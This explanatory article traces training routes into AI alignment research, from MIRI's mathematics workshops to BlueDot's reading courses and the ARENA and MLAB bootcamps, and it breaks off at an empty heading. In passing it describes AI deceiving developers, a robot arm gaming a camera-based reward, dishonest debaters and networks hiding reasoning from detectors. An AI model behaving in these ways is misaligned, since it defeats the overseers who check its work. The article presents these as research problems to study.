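# Engineering bootcamps and courses as a route into empirical AI alignment research

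## The training programmes and the basic terms

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its makers and users intend, and alignment research is the attempt to solve it. Since 2021, a small group of courses has offered newcomers a way into the technical side of this research. Some are online reading groups. Others are bootcamps, where participants spend several weeks doing programming exercises full-time, mostly in pairs, in a shared office in Berkeley or London. The organiser pays for their travel, housing and food. People in the field call both kinds of training "upskilling", meaning study that makes a person employable in a field, as distinct from doing research in it.

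### Three kinds of alignment research

Empirical alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. For example, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory in Berkeley, studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it sentences such as "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", which the model completes with "Bob" rather than "Alice". They then worked out which parts of the model produce that answer and what each part contributes. Such experiments need few resources, and a researcher can rerun the model with one feature of the input changed and everything else the same, which a biologist can almost never do with an animal.

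Theoretical alignment work uses definitions, proofs and formal models. Its best-known branch is agent foundations, the programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which seeks mathematical accounts of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant set out the open problems in *Embedded Agents* (2018), which EA Cambridge (2021) put on the syllabus of the first large reading course. A real AI system is part of its environment, so it is smaller than the world it has to model, and other things in that world can alter it. Textbook theories of rational choice instead treat the agent as outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. Theorists try to say precisely what good reasoning would be for an agent inside its environment, a question that experiments on present-day models don't settle.

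Conceptual work clarifies the problem by argument, with or without mathematics. The same Cambridge syllabus includes a 2019 argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that a system may learn the wrong goal even when its trainer rewards exactly the right behaviour, if the wrong goal earns the same reward during training. A program that learns to leave mazes whose exits are always green might have learned to look for exits or for green things, and the trainer cannot tell which from its record in training. Researchers call this the problem of inner alignment. Outer alignment is the separate problem of specifying the right reward. The distinction came from argument, and it later gave experimenters something to look for.

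### Networks, tensors and transformers

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Its input, such as text, an image or the state of a game, is first turned into numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. The final numbers might represent the next word or the label of a picture. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, none of them chosen by hand.

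Programs store all these numbers in tensors. A tensor is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions. A list has one dimension, a table has two, and a stack of tables has three. If a programmer gives GPT-2 small eight sentences at once, each twenty tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the model represents each token with 768 numbers, so the batch is a tensor of size 8 by 20 by 768. Much of a beginner's difficulty is remembering what each dimension represents.

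Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a number called the loss measures how wrong they are. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. The training program shifts every weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process with new examples, often many thousands of times. This process is called gradient descent, and backpropagation is the efficient method of calculating all the directions in one pass backwards through the layers. Much of the worry about alignment arises because developers choose the loss and the examples but end up with weights that score well without any explanation of why they work.

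PyTorch is a Python library that most neural-network research code uses. It provides tensors, records the calculations performed on them, and computes gradients automatically.

The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. It keeps a list of numbers for every token in the text. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the sentence about the apple, the numbers for the last word can therefore reflect that Alice has appeared twice and Bob once. Other components process each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token.

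Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the computations its parts perform. A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out one identified computation, and Redwood's account of the Bob-and-Alice sentences describes one. Researchers do not all use the term "mechanistic interpretability" in the same way, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, focuses on causal methods, in which a researcher changes something inside the model and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The survey discusses risks as well as benefits, since a better understanding of models may also help developers make them more capable.

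Redwood counted explaining a sentence about apples as work on AI safety because it hoped such research would eventually help detect deception. Two systems might behave identically, and equally helpfully, on every training example, one for the right reasons and the other because it is deceiving its developers. Tests of behaviour on those examples could not tell the two apart, but Redwood hoped that mature interpretability methods would.

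### The programmes, 2021 to 2026

MIRI ran mathematical workshops for years before these courses existed. The newer courses began with EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In 2021 the group ran an online course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) Participants met in groups of four to six, with a facilitator, for an hour and a half a week. An optional opening week introduced beginners to neural networks and gradient descent. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit founded in 2022, succeeded the Cambridge organisers. It says it has trained more than 5,000 people since then across its courses on technical safety, governance and biosecurity.

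The bootcamps addressed the gap between reading about transformers and being able to build one. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure (2021) invited applications for the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), three weeks of machine-learning engineering in Berkeley in January 2022. They expected about 20 people, and 28 took part, according to Redwood's call for a second round. Redwood ran that round in August 2022. The following winter it moved from teaching to research with REMIX, a month in which newcomers tried to explain the behaviour of small language models.

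ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, continues the bootcamp format and now runs in London. Its second run lasted six weeks, from 22 May to 30 June 2023. By ARENA 4.0, in September 2024, the organisers had shortened the programme to four or five weeks, with the first week optional, and they have kept that length since. ARENA 5.0 followed in April and May 2025, ARENA 6.0 in September 2025 and ARENA 7.0 in January 2026. ARENA 8.0 finished on 26 June 2026, and ARENA (2026) has announced a ninth run. Alongside the week on interpretability, the syllabus now includes a week on evals, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

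| Programme | Dates | Organiser | Length | Size | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | 2021 | EA Cambridge | 8 weeks, then several weeks for a project | About 150 participants and 25 facilitators in one 2021 cohort | Reading and weekly discussion |
| BlueDot's courses | 2022 on | BlueDot Impact | In 2026, mostly 25 to 30 hours, over five days or five weeks | Over 5,000 people across all subjects; groups of about 8 | Reading and discussion |
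| MLAB, first run | January 2022 | Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure | 3 weeks and an optional fourth | 28 | Writing neural networks in PyTorch |
| MLAB, second run | August 2022 | Redwood Research | About 3 weeks planned | About 40 places planned | The same, with more interpretability planned |
| REMIX | Winter 2022–23 | Redwood Research | A month | 30 to 50 places planned | Interpretability research on small models |
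| ARENA, runs 1 to 7 | First run before May 2023; seventh 5 January to 6 February 2026 | ARENA | 6 weeks in 2023; 4 to 5 weeks from 2024 | 27 in the sixth run, 29 in the seventh | Programming exercises and a final project |
| ARENA 8.0 | 25 May to 26 June 2026 | ARENA | 5 weeks, the first optional | 27 started, 26 finished | Exercises on transformers, reinforcement learning and evals, then a project |
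| ARENA 9.0 | Announced for 5 October to 6 November 2026 | ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks | About 30 places planned | As in 8.0 |

Reading courses can take many more participants than bootcamps because a facilitator needs only a video call and a reading list, while a bootcamp needs desks, computing power, beds, and teaching assistants who can debug other people's code. One cohort of the Cambridge reading course had more than 145 participants, which is the total the last five ARENA runs would have had if each had 29 places.

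### From reader to researcher

The usual route has four stages. The first is a reading course that teaches the arguments and vocabulary, and a newcomer can start it without leaving a job or degree. BlueDot recommends taking its general course on AGI strategy first, then its technical safety course, then a 30-hour project with weekly mentoring.

The next step is a full-time engineering bootcamp. ARENA looks for applicants who code well in Python, know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and have a solid idea of how they might contribute to technical safety. A reading course is the obvious place to develop that idea. *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (2025), OAISI's notice for a two-week course that uses some of ARENA's material, gives AI Safety Fundamentals (the later name of the Cambridge course) as an example of suitable preparation. Bootcamps commonly end with a capstone,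 a short project in which participants replicate a published result or try something small of their own. ARENA's capstone lasts a week.

Most research takes longer than a week, so the third stage is a mentored fellowship, in which fellows spend some months on a research project under a supervisor. *MATS Research* (2024), a grant notice from the funder Open Philanthropy, describes MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, as combining talks and workshops with mentored research and introductions to safety researchers in Berkeley. LASR Labs runs a similar full-time programme in London. The fourth stage is a job, typically at an organisation that tests or studies advanced models, such as Apollo Research, METR or the UK AI Security Institute. BlueDot, ARENA, LASR Labs and Apollo Research all work from the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office in Shoreditch, where participants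 meet possible supervisors and employers at lunch.

The sequence shows how the programmes fit together, but many people skip steps or take them out of order. ARENA describes itself as not truly entry-level. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0, twelve held or were working towards doctorates, and eight had come from safety work or another fellowship. Six had secured full-time jobs in the field before the bootcamp began and used it to prepare for them. Redwood hired three participants straight from the first MLAB. REMIX combined two stages, with one week of exercises followed by research.

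The content of the middle of the route is more contentious than the order of its parts. At the first MLAB, participants were surprised to find so little about alignment in the main curriculum. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy, had left alignment out on purpose. In his view, alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so a learner might as well study the systems directly and apply the knowledge to alignment later. This argument is reasonable for someone who intends to run experiments but much weaker for someone who wants to prove theorems about agents, though Shlegeris thought the bootcamp was worth the time of many future theorists too. The first question about these programmes is therefore what they taught people to count as alignment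 skill, and how that came to mean fluency in PyTorch and practice in analysing the internals of transformers.

The bootcamps gave more time to interpretability than to mathematical and conceptual training. The 2021 Cambridge syllabus had covered interpretability and MIRI's mathematics in a single week on other paradigms for safety work, with two readings on each. The bootcamps then built whole days of exercises on interpretability, but their published schedules have no day on embedded agents. The closest MLAB came was an optional day on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Theory was still available at later stages, since MATS's category for theoretical alignment and formal methods includes researchers from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theoretical foundations of mechanistic interpretability. But a newcomer who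 wanted to do that kind of work had to learn the mathematics somewhere other than MLAB or ARENA.

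## Mathematical training before the bootcamps

From 2012 until early 2020, people usually learned that mathematics at MIRI. The first workshop listed in MIRI's *Research Workshops* was a week in Berkeley in November 2012. Four people, including Paul Christiano and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked on how a program that rewrites itself could trust the new version. Five more workshops took place by the end of 2013. The longest lasted three weeks, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, hosted one on mathematical logic and probability theory.

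Between May and August 2015, MIRI ran six introductory three-day workshops, each with at most 11 people, including staff. Three covered decision theory, two covered uncertainty about mathematical facts, and one covered how an agent can reason about agents more intelligent than itself. Staff presented open problems, and participants started projects on them. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), the workshops were meant to ease a "talent bottleneck" by finding more people who could do MIRI-style research.

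### The reading list

People who wanted to prepare for a workshop, or couldn't get into one, could use a reading list. In *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, Nate Soares told students to start with set theory, computability and logic, and probability theory, then to pick one research topic and study it in depth. He described the research as "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering or practical machine learning". MIRI announced that his guide replaced an older course list by Louie Helm. According to *MIRI Research Guide*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the new list dropped the old recommendations on machine learning, algorithms and functional programming. An introductory machine-learning course later returned to the list, but MIRI made only light changes to the guide after 2015.

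One of Soares's examples shows the kind of question a student was preparing for. A short program represents the universe, and a piece of code inside it represents an agent. The agent can output One, Two or Three, which lead to a low, a medium and a high payoff. Its internal table wrongly lists Two as leading to the high payoff, so it outputs Two and gets the medium one. To say that Three would have been better, we have to consider what would happen if the agent output Three, but its code is fixed and always outputs Two, so it is unclear what that would mean. We could replace the code, but we would then have to decide what else in the universe changes with it, for instance if another program contains a copy of the agent. Soares wrote that no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals existed, even for someone with unlimited computing power.

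The second example is a closed box containing a contraption that carries a ball to one of two exits. Probability theory can describe the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which contraption is in the box. Someone else might have the complete blueprint but not have had time to work out where the ball goes. Standard probability theory can't describe this second kind of uncertainty, which MIRI called logical uncertainty, because it assumes that reasoners already know every consequence of what they know.

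Soares said that researchers generally joined MIRI either by attending a workshop and getting to know the staff, or by making progress on an open problem on their own and telling MIRI about it. The quickest way to tell MIRI was to post a solution on its research forum.

### Summer fellows, local groups and workshops for programmers

The longest course was the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, first ran it for MIRI in July 2015, over three weeks. The organisers looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. They repeated the programme every summer until 2019, for a time under the name AI Summer Fellows Program. Entry became more competitive. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) gives more than 170 applications for 30 places in 2018, compared with 50 for 20 places in 2017. The 2018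 programme ran from 27 June to 14 July, according to the announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program* (2018). MIRI called it more mathematical than the previous one. Participants finished by publishing their own analyses, including one on conceptual problems with utility functions.

The 2019 programme took place from 9 to 24 August in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* describes it as a retreat for mathematicians and programmers, with rationality training, a broad introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety and several days of research alongside staff. The organisers interviewed finalists in April and provided free food and lodging. The event notice, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program* (2019), lists four abilities they hoped to improve in participants: accounting for their own biases, noticing where an argument doesn't connect, following the disagreements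 among leading researchers, and finding good questions and making progress on them. None of these is a branch of mathematics, so the organisers apparently expected applicants to have mathematical ability already and aimed to teach them judgement about research.

Students elsewhere could join a MIRIx group. Scott Garrabrant, then a mathematics doctoral student at UCLA, and a few others had wanted to run their own small workshops, and MIRI suggested the name by analogy with TEDx. In May 2014 MIRI (2014) offered to pay the expenses of mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers who organised such meetings. A meeting could be a research workshop lasting several days, or some friends reading MIRI papers together before going out to dinner. MIRI sponsored 36 of these events in 2015, according to its *2015 in Review* (2016), and its page for the programme eventually listed 15 groups,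 from Canberra to Zagreb. MIRI wrote on that page that it paid for the meetings because it wanted more people to think about AI safety and wanted to find researchers to invite to its main workshops or to hire. In March 2019 MIRI (2019) released a field guide with advice for the groups.

In 2018, MIRI and CFAR started AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops for a different audience. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four-day workshops in Bodega Bay, with travel paid from anywhere in the world. It says that participants came largely from communities whose thinking styles seemed suited to the problem, such as functional programmers, who write software in a style close to mathematical functions. The sessions combined rationality training with forecasting, competing views of where the technical problems lie, and possible research paths. MIRI ran eight workshops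 in 2018, and later ones had about 15 participants each. An organiser explained in 2019 that AIRCS focused more on computer science and less on mathematics than the summer programme did.

### Sperner's lemma in one dimension

By 2018 newcomers were asking Garrabrant, by then MIRI's research lead for agent foundations, what mathematics to study. That November, *Fixed Point Exercises* (Garrabrant 2018) gave two answers: the introductory class in every subfield, and enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. The sequence that includes the post, *Fixed Points*, contains about 30 exercises in three sets, on topology, diagonal arguments and iteration. Participants in the summer programme had tested the exercises.

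The first exercise is to prove the simplest case of Sperner's lemma. A path consists of points joined by edges. Its left end is blue, its right end is green, and each point in between is either colour. The task is to show that the number of edges whose two ends differ in colour is odd.

The path blue, green, green, blue, green has four edges, which are blue–green, green–green, green–blue and blue–green. Three of them have ends of different colors, and three is odd.

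To prove this, we walk along the path from left to right and keep track of the current colour, which changes exactly when we cross an edge whose ends differ in colour. We start on blue, so we are on blue after an even number of changes and on green after an odd number. Since we finish on green, we have crossed an odd number of such edges.

An odd number can't be zero, so at least one edge has a blue end and a green end. That is enough to prove that every continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. Divide the interval into n equal pieces and treat 0, 1 and the dividing points as the path. Colour a point x blue if f(x) ≥ x and green if f(x) < x. The point 0 is blue because f(0) ≥ 0. If f(1) = 1, then 1 is a fixed point and the proof is finished. Otherwise f(1) < 1, so the point 1 is green and the lemma applies. Some piece of length 1/n therefore has one end where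 f(x) ≥ x and another where f(x) < x.

As n grows, the blue ends of these pieces form an infinite sequence inside [0, 1], and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem guarantees that some of them converge to a point x*. The matching green ends also converge to x*, because the lengths of the pieces shrink to zero. Since f is continuous, the blue ends give f(x*) ≥ x* and the green ends give f(x*) ≤ x*, so f(x*) = x*.

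For example, if f(x) = 1 − x² and the interval is divided into ten pieces, 0.6 is blue because f(0.6) = 0.64, and 0.7 is green because f(0.7) = 0.51. With a hundred pieces, the colour changes between 0.61 and 0.62, and the fixed point is about 0.618. Garrabrant also asked why the theorem fails if the interval excludes its endpoints. One counterexample is f(x) = x/2, whose only fixed point is the excluded endpoint 0.

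The proof for the interval needs only one edge of mixed colour, but the two-dimensional exercise uses the fact that the number of such edges is odd. The student divides a large triangle into small ones and colours every corner point red, blue or green, with no red on the bottom side, no green on the left and no blue on the right. The student then has to show that an odd number of small triangles have all three colours. The bottom side runs from a blue corner to a green one, so by the first exercise it contains an odd number of blue–green edges, and the other two sides contain none. To finish the proof, the student can add up the blue–green edges of every small triangle. A triangle with all three colours contributes one, and any other triangle contributes none or two. Each blue–green edge inside the large triangle is counted twice, so the total is odd because the number of blue–green edges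 on the outside is odd. The number of three-coloured triangles is therefore odd too. Later exercises extend this to any number of dimensions and end with theorems by Brouwer and Kakutani that economists use to show that markets have equilibrium prices.

### Why an agent needs fixed points

Garrabrant thought the exercises prepared people for agent foundations, where an agent has to reason about itself and about others that are reasoning about it, though he did not think they were directly relevant to AI safety.

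Suppose a forecaster announces the probability p of a traffic jam, and drivers who hear the forecast change their plans, so that the real probability becomes 1 − p². An announcement of 0.9 makes the real probability 0.19. The forecast is accurate only if p = 1 − p², which happens at about 0.618, the fixed point found above. By the theorem, an accurate forecast exists as long as the drivers' response is continuous. If they all stay at home when p is at least one half and all drive when it is lower, the real probability jumps from 1 to 0 and no forecast is accurate. One fix is to let the drivers toss coins when p is exactly one half. The real probability at that point can then take any value, including one half, which makes an accurate forecast possible.

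Kakutani's theorem covers this kind of repair in general. MIRI's researchers used it to construct reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. MIRI valued these oracles because they avoid paradoxes that normally arise when agents reason about equally powerful agents. One of the exercises illustrates a drawback of the theorem, which is that it proves a fixed point exists without giving a way to find it, or a principled way to choose when there are several.

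The second set of exercises covers diagonal arguments, in which one feeds a description of something back into the thing itself. Students write a program that prints its own source code, and later prove Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system such as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S.

Löb's theorem creates a problem for an agent building a successor. Suppose the agent acts only on what it can prove, and the successor will use the same rules of proof. Before handing over, the agent would want to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. The theorem implies that it can do this only for statements it can already prove, so it can't establish general trust in a reasoner just like itself. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle, and it was the subject of the first workshop.

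Löb's theorem also applies to cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Imagine two programs that can read each other's code, each written to cooperate if it can prove that the other will. Let S be the statement that both cooperate. If S is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and so will cooperate, which makes S true. The programs can prove this themselves, so by Löb's theorem they can prove S, and both cooperate. Participants in the three-week workshop of 2013 developed this idea into a paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Andrew Critch, who also attended the workshop, later proved a version for programs with limited resources.

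In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares gave the purpose of such results as "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI did not expect the results to show anyone how to build a safe system. The argument depends on whether today's ideas of an agent and its goals are too confused for engineers to work with. Soares believed they were, but admitted that the evidence was mostly abstract argument, with few demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. That made it hard for an outsider or a student to tell whether the training was working.

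### Hires and alumni

The early workshops worked as a way to recruit researchers. MIRI hired four research fellows in 2015 (Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant), and all four appear on the attendance lists of earlier workshops. Soares, who later ran MIRI, is also listed at two workshops from his time at Google. Garrabrant attended an introductory workshop in May 2015 and the first summer programme in July. MIRI called him one of its most impressive attendees in *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015), and he joined in December. The number of hires was small because MIRI itself was small, with a core research team that grew from three people to six that year.

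The yield from AIRCS was lower. MIRI reported that one of the 2018 participants had joined its staff full-time, four had taken internships and around ten had good prospects of joining within a year. Several more had gone to other safety organisations. If the eight workshops had about 15 participants each, as the later ones did, MIRI immediately hired one person out of about 120.

Some alumni became known for other kinds of alignment research. Jan Leike attended workshops in 2013 and 2015, used reflective oracles to solve an old problem in game theory, and later worked at DeepMind. Evan Hubinger was a MIRI intern when he and his colleagues developed the argument about inner alignment. One of his co-authors, Vladimir Mikulik, was the contact for the MIRIx group in Oxford. The lists can't show how much the training helped any of them, because MIRI invited people who were already good at mathematics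 and kept no comparison group.

### The turn to engineers and the end of the programmes

MIRI began seeking engineers as well as mathematicians before the bootcamps existed. It said in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) that it wanted to hire exceptional software engineers. A year later Soares explained that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician, but its new projects could use good engineers from many backgrounds. By March 2019 MIRI was advising programmers who read the research guide to apply for AIRCS and an engineering job, and telling them they needed no prior knowledge of its research.

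MIRI wanted new foundations for optimisation as an alternative to gradient descent, and wrote much of its code in Haskell, a functional language, so these engineers were not preparing for the work that MLAB would later teach. MIRI kept most of this research private and continued its work on agent foundations alongside it.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about, the projects begun in 2017, had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left. His assessment did not extend to the mathematics in the reading list, and the same update described two mathematical frameworks, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, as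 MIRI's most interesting public work of the year.

MIRI then spent 2021 and 2022 reconsidering its strategy and had, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), "scaled-back alignment research ambitions". In 2023 it turned to policy and public communication, with research as a third aim. Malo Bourgon (2024) explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, while the public reaction to ChatGPT had made government action seem more possible. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that communication and policy were now the top priority, though MIRI still supported some technical research. One commenter on Bourgon's post objected that the change would achieve little politically and would put people off technical work.

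MIRI said much less about why it stopped teaching. It had expected to run ten AIRCS workshops in 2020, but it held the last ones in late 2019 and early 2020, just before the pandemic. In March 2020 it moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas. The pandemic is the likely reason for the initial break, but it doesn't explain why the workshops never resumed. In June 2022 MIRI said it was hiring less and was not running AIRCS. It didn't say that the reduced hiring was the reason, but that is a reasonable inference, since the workshops had recruited engineers for projects that had since failed.

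The other programmes are less well documented. The list of research workshops ends in July 2018. The organisers of the summer programme were considering a shorter version for 2020, but the last programme on record is from 2019, and MIRI did not mention the summer programme in its review of 2020. MIRI closed MIRIx in 2024, thanking the organisers but giving no reason. The closure is consistent with the move to policy, but MIRI did not make that link either.

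By 2022 the main reading course, whose syllabus Richard Ngo compiled, gave agent foundations only part of one week. In June of that year MIRI added a last note to Soares's guide, pointing newcomers to a few newer resources and suggesting they contact Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research with further questions. Shlegeris had been the contact for AIRCS in 2019 and was about to run the second MLAB.

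## BlueDot's reading courses from 2021 to 2026

The reading course that Ngo designed in Cambridge grew far larger than MIRI's summer programme, which had 30 places in its largest recorded year. BlueDot took over the course in 2022 and has published several totals for the people it has trained across all its subjects. An older total is 5,000, and in May 2026 BlueDot Impact reported more than 7,000 alumni. The newest total, published in late November 2026 on BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, the page for the current technical course, is more than 10,000 since 2022. The page doesn't define "trained", so the figure may include people who dropped out.

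### A week on the course

The 2022 version began with an optional introduction to machine learning, followed by seven weeks of reading. Participants set aside about two hours before each meeting for the core readings and one exercise of their choice from a short list. The organisers grouped people by how much they already knew about machine learning and safety. The early weeks covered the arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous, and the later ones covered proposed solutions. Ngo wrote in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* that the course "doesn't aim to teach practical programming or machine learning skills". He referred people who mainly wanted those skills to a list of other courses and textbooks.

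A participant could still learn some machine learning without writing a program. One exercise in the introductory week is to work out what would happen to a network without its nonlinearities, the simple functions that each layer applies after multiplying and adding. In a network with one input, x, and two layers, the first layer might double x and add 1, and the second might triple the result and subtract 2. The output would be 3(2x + 1) − 2 = 6x + 1, which a single layer could calculate. Any number of such layers can be reduced to one in the same way, so extra layers would not let the network calculate anything new.

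If we put a common nonlinearity between the two layers that replaces negative numbers with zero, the output is −2 when x is below −1/2 and 6x + 1 when x is above it. The graph now has a bend, which multiplying and adding alone can't produce. With enough bends, a network can approximate very complicated curves.

Other exercises were about telling similar ideas apart. The second week covered failures of outer and inner alignment, which Ngo called reward misspecification (a wrong reward) and goal misgeneralisation (a wrong goal learned from a correct reward). In one exercise, participants had to explain why some well-known training failures were examples of reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralisation, and then propose an experiment that could demonstrate goal misgeneralisation.

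Reynolds, one of the course's paid facilitators, describes a failure that makes a good test case in the notes *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. Researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to grab a ball, but the arm learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it had grabbed the ball. The arm did what earned the reward, but the reward was faulty because the people judging the arm relied on what they saw. By contrast, an experiment on goal misgeneralisation needs two goals that earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. With the program that learned to leave mazes through green exits, an experimenter could build a new maze with a red exit and a green lamp in a dead end, then see where the program goes.

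Participants had to produce a design but did not have to build the maze. An exercise from the interpretability week also required them to design an experiment but not to run it. Suppose developers can detect an unwanted pattern of reasoning inside a network and train the network to avoid it. The experiment had to test whether the network had dropped the pattern or was doing the same reasoning in a form the developers could no longer detect.

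Some meetings included an activity as well as a discussion. In the week on supervising AI systems, participants played a game based on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The judge might be able to spot a false step in an argument even if they couldn't answer the question alone. A debater who makes one false statement loses. That week's readings included an objection, based on experiments with human debaters, that a dishonest debater can make an argument too complicated for anyone to find the mistake.

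After the last reading week, participants had four weeks for a project. Ngo expected them to spend at least ten hours on it. They could practise a technical skill, explain existing work or explore something new. Beginners could train a network on a standard dataset, and people interested in theory could do some of Garrabrant's fixed point exercises. Others summarised or criticised a reading, or looked for an unknown property of a language model by giving it prompts. Participants presented their results to their group at a final session, and unfinished work was acceptable.

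### Four syllabuses compared

The table gives the minutes of core reading and video in four versions of the course, excluding exercises. The 2022 figures are sums of the times Ngo gave for each item. The early 2023 times come from BlueDot's archived copy of that course, including BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8* (2023), and the later ones come from the unit pages of the courses that replaced it. BlueDot divided the subject differently each time, so some rows combine several weeks.

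| Topic | 2022 | Early 2023 | Late 2024 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to machine learning | 130, optional | 45, optional | Part of the next row | A separate two-hour course |
| Advanced AI and why it might go wrong | 265 | 290 | 250 | At least 110 |
| Choosing safer training data | None | None | None | 35 |
| Learning from human feedback | 70 and one paper | Part of the row on what might go wrong | 140 | 35 |
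| Supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check | 110 | 195 | 100 | 25, with other techniques |
| Robustness and control | Part of human feedback | Part of supervision | 100 | 50 |
| Interpretability | 95 | 120 | 120 | 95 |
| Evals | None | None | Part of governance | 40, and one company's documents |
| Governance | 50 | 94 | 80 | No separate unit |
| Threats such as coups and pandemics | None | None | None | 50 |
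| Agent foundations | 25 to 30 | 100, as an alternative to governance | None | None |
| Careers | 30 | 55 | A unit with no time given | A unit with no reading time given |

Reynolds gives somewhat different times for early 2023, about 100 minutes for interpretability and 80 for governance, but the same 100 minutes for agent foundations.

Interpretability made up about 15% of the reading in 2022, excluding the optional week. It makes up about 20% of the timed reading in the current course, because BlueDot shortened most of the other topics. The 20% figure is rough because some parts of the current course have no listed time.

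The interpretability readings changed more than the reading time did. Of the five core readings in 2022, two were about networks that recognise images, one was about how the chess program AlphaZero came to represent human chess concepts, and one was about finding and changing facts stored in a GPT language model. The fifth compared interpretability to reverse-engineering a computer program. The two readings closest to what the bootcamps taught, Redwood's account of the Bob-and-Alice circuit and a 90-minute mathematical treatment of transformers, were optional.

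By late 2024, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* had added one essay that lists ways interpretability might make AI safer and another that rejects almost all of them. It kept *Zoom In*, an essay on the 2022 list that explains how networks build complicated features out of simple ones. Participants in the March 2024 round also looked through the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to split a model's internal values into parts that each have one meaning.

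The current version is less about circuits. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* begins with 35 minutes of introductions and interviews, along with an article that calls the search for mechanistic explanations misguided. The next hour covers more practical methods. One is the probe, a small classifier meant to detect a property, such as whether a statement is made up, from a model's internal values. Another is monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

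### What happened to agent foundations

Interpretability and MIRI's mathematical work on agent foundations had shared a week. In 2022 Ngo gave interpretability its own week and moved agent foundations to the last week, with governance and careers. Participants read the opening part of *Embedded Agents*, which took 15 minutes, and then one of three blog posts. The first post was about logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The second introduced Garrabrant's alternative to the standard mathematics of causation. The third described diagrams for working out what a trained agent has an incentive to do.

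Ngo told participants that researchers disagreed about how relevant such work was to systems based on deep learning. He suggested that groups discuss cases in which new mathematics had let scientists understand something that had confused them, and how much hope those cases should give for agent foundations. That is a good question to ask about MIRI's idea of deconfusion, but 25 minutes of reading gave groups little basis for answering it.

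The subject grew in early 2023, when its reading list, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8*, ran to an hour and 40 minutes. The list added a reading on decision theory and an introduction to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Part of the growth came from an article on how AI systems might fail to cooperate, which had been a governance reading in 2022 and was now listed under agent foundations.

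Groups also no longer had to read about agent foundations. According to Reynolds, governance was the default topic for the seventh week, but a group could choose agent foundations instead. His group did, although he would have preferred governance. BlueDot's archived copy has the two topics as separate units, so someone studying alone can do both. BlueDot Impact's advanced course, Alignment 201, assigned almost three hours of reading in *Unit 7* to people who chose the agent foundations track.

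BlueDot Impact replaced its 2023 syllabus in 2024, and the new one did not include agent foundations. The March 2024 session plans went from interpretability to technical governance and then to ways of contributing. In December 2024, BlueDot published *What we didn't cover in our October 2024 AI Alignment course*, a post by Adam Jones, who worked on its curriculum. The post listed agent foundations, with the same description BlueDot had published for the June round. The current course has no unit on agent foundations either.

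### BlueDot's reasons

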